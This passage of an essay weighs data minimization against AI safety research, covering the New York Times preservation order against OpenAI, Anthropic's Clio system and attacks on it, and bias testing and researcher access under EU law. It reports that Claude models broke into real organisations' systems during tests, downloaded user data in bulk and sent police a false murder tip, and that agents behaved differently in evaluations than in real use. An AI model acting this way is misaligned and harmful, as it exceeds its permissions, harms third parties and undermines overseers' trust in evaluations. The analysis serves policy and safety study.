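A court can also override a company's deletion policy. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that a federal court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep its chat logs so that the New York Times could investigate possible copyright violations. The order covered chats that users had deleted, including those of paying subscribers, but not those of ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or zero-retention customers. OpenAI appealed, arguing that the order made it break its promises to users.

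The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, ended that duty as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of mostly news-related websites, wherever the users were.

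Stored chats remained an issue in the case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that the judge had told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

The preservation order did not help safety research, because OpenAI could use the preserved chats only to meet its legal obligations. But a small, audited legal and security team had access to them, which suggests that a company can keep chats for one narrow purpose without opening them to the rest of its staff. A safety team could store evidence of an incident in the same way.

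### Incidents discovered months later

Some safety investigations depend on old records. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts. One of those recorded a fourth incident, from January.

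Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

If Anthropic had deleted all its transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence from January. But privacy law wouldn't normally require that, because these transcripts mostly recorded models doing exercises rather than people using a product. Some did involve personal data, as when Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk. A developer could usually remove those users' details and still keep the record of what the model did.

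Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, relied on stored transcripts for at least one of its cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and the police heard about it on October 7. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, which were 72 days old by then. The police department had marked the tip as spam and didn't know it existed.

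These cases are strong evidence for keeping logs of what models do in tests for a year or more, but much weaker evidence for keeping customers' chats that long.

### Clio, step by step

For customers' chats, Anthropic built a system that studies patterns of use without staff having to read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, leaving out private details. Ordinary software counts things like the number of messages.
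2. Clio groups conversations whose descriptions are similar.
3. A model looks at samples from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. Clio sorts the groups into a hierarchy, so that a broad category like writing help contains narrower ones.
5. An analyst browses the groups on a map or in a tree.

Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information about individuals, small organisations or villages.

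To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a much smaller company could afford a similar system.

Clio can find misuse that no single chat reveals. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation looked harmless, but together the accounts were a coordinated spam operation. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's automated safety filters, which often flagged people who wanted help with a job application and missed translations of sexually explicit text.

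Clio's main weakness is rare behaviour. One person planning an attack doesn't form a group, and the minimum group size that protects privacy would hide that person anyway. Because these are the people a misuse team most needs to find, Anthropic turns off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check for enforcement, and a few authorised staff can link results to individual accounts. Clio also has to read the original chats, so it reduces the number of people who see them but not the number of chats the company has to store.

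There is some dispute about how private the summaries are. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio loaded with artificial medical chats. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, with almost no false answers. Checks by another model failed to detect major leaks.

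Anthropic commissioned its own audit in 2026, when it shared Clio's results with outsiders. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released summaries and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group.

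The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers. The Imperial team worked from published summaries, while Annamalai and colleagues assumed an attacker who could also influence what Clio analysed. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that sharing results with more outsiders gives more people a motive and an opportunity to attack, and that only a formal mathematical guarantee would be enough. Clio's summaries are much safer to share than raw chats, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a system of this kind produces anonymous data.

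### Testing for bias

A developer can't check whether a recruitment tool treats ethnic groups differently without knowing or estimating some applicants' ethnicity, which is special category data. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. Providers could process special category data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They had to restrict access to the data, avoid sharing it with other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias.

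In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. It also proposed relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", which the Council opposed. Parliament approved the final amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amended law appears to combine the wider exception with the stricter test.

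The exception is useful, but using it doesn't require a huge dataset. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants from one ethnic group and 10% from another. With about 430 qualified applicants from each group, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Outsiders can sometimes test for bias without a company's data. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru labelled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament by gender and skin type, and used them to test three commercial systems that guess gender from a face. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testers can also give a chatbot the same CV under different invented names. Checking how a system treats its real users is harder for outsiders, especially under a condition that keeps sensitive data from other parties.

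### Auditing training data

Minimization can make training data safer. CIPL notes that scraped datasets may include child sexual abuse material. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the image dataset LAION-5B linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of such abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, then released a cleaned version in August 2024. The researchers could check LAION-5B because it was public, but nobody outside a closed developer can run the same check on its training data.

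CIPL also recommends that developers keep training data for as short a time as possible after training. This would protect the people in the data, but it could prevent an auditor from checking later whether a model was trained on unlawful material. A developer could reduce the conflict by keeping a list of its sources and filters and a digital fingerprint of each document. An auditor could then check whether a particular document was in the dataset without the developer keeping its text, though an edited copy would not match.

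### What outside researchers can study

Unlike most outside researchers, developers can compare their safety tests with real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) made this comparison for six models at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, examining how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right. An outsider with only the test results could easily have underestimated how safe the models were in use.

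Independent researchers have to rely on data that people donate or publish. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) draws on 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and from the coding agents used at Transluce, the research organisation that published the work. WildChat, the best-known public collection of chats, came from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges that such datasets skew towards casual use and that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs".

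In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 Claude conversations. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks (those that affect others or are hard to undo) in more than half of the conversations it studied. The Oxford group looked at how Claude's behaviour related to users' feelings, such as whether people pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed.

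The researchers saw only Clio's summaries. The agreements allowed them to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic, but Anthropic chose the partners and ran the analysis. It also removed or edited groups of conversations, covering between 3% and 4.3% of the total in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how people got around its safeguards. Anthropic left out business customers. METR's sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. If coding agent use differs among people who refused, METR's results will not reflect this.

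The researchers couldn't read the Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Anthropic's staff refine such questions over several weeks, but the company found that repeated privacy reviews made this impractical for outsiders. Interviews are another way to study effects on users. Anthropic runs its own and may share the answers with outside researchers, depending on what participants choose.

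All this access is voluntary, but Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, can compel companies to provide it. Vetted researchers may request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections. The rule covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which for most of the largest companies is Ireland's media regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025.

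How far the Act covers chatbots is uncertain. Grok inside X and Meta's assistant inside Instagram arguably fall under those platforms' existing duties, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X that covers Grok. The Act covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it. A designation might still cover only search, leaving out most conversations in which people ask for advice about an illness or a marriage.

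Strict privacy rules could make this imbalance worse. If a law lets a company monitor its own chats for safety but makes sharing them legally risky, the company will learn a good deal about misuse that universities, regulators and smaller developers won't. Developers of open-weight models are at a particular disadvantage, because they get no logs from people who run the models on their own computers. Safety knowledge would then be concentrated in the few companies with the most users.

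### The safety case for keeping less

Storing less data also makes people safer. If usage is steady, a company that keeps every chat for five years holds about 60 times as many chats as one that deletes them after 30 days, and a single breach could expose them all. CIPL, which generally defends large datasets, accepts that holding less data gives attackers less to steal.

Chat data can leak without a break-in at the company. In July, Willison (2026) described how the researcher Ayush Paul had found a hole in Claude's defences that could leak what it remembered from a user's past chats. An assistant with no memory of those chats would have had much less to leak. A court can also order a company to hand over logs that users assumed were private, as in the New York Times case.

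Years of chats can also show what a person is afraid of, whom they trust and when they are lonely. A company could use this to target advertising or keep people talking, and a thief could use it for blackmail. A persuasive model could use it to choose the argument most likely to work on that person. Minimization reduces all of these risks, including those that arise if a company's owners or policies change after users have confided in its product.

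Safety monitoring itself reduces users' privacy. If Anthropic's filters still make the mistakes that Clio found in 2024, some of the chats the company keeps for two years are from people who only wanted help with a CV.

### Real conflicts and convenient ones

Data minimization conflicts most clearly with research on slow effects on users. To find out whether people become dependent on a chatbot, researchers need to follow the same people for months or years. Short retention periods prevent this, and so does Clio's practice of drawing a new sample for each study. Volunteers could agree to have their chats kept for longer, but people who are already dependent might be less willing to take part. Data minimization also conflicts with investigating rare, serious misuse, because someone has to be able to read the chat and identify the account.

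Other conflicts are easier to resolve. The law already lets companies keep evidence for legal claims, and bias tests need data from far fewer people than training does. OpenAI's objection to the preservation order was partly self-interested, because the logs could have helped its opponents, but the order did override its users' deletions.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding test transcripts that involve no users. After Anthropic's July disclosure, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which periods, models and types of test the company's scan had covered, and whether it could confirm that there had been only three incidents. Answering would have revealed nothing about any customer. Anthropic later agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff, which suggests that confidentiality agreements can address most of the legitimate concerns about secrets and security.

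Facebook provided the best-known example of using privacy as an excuse to block research. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, citing its privacy settlement with the FTC. Volunteers for the study had installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw. Two days later an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement didn't prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

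Companies can also use safety as an excuse to keep data they want for training. A law could let them keep flagged chats for investigations and for training misuse filters, but bar them from training general-purpose models on those chats. Purpose limitation already supports this separation, but a regulator would have to check that companies maintain it, since the safety and training teams work for the same company and may use the same servers.
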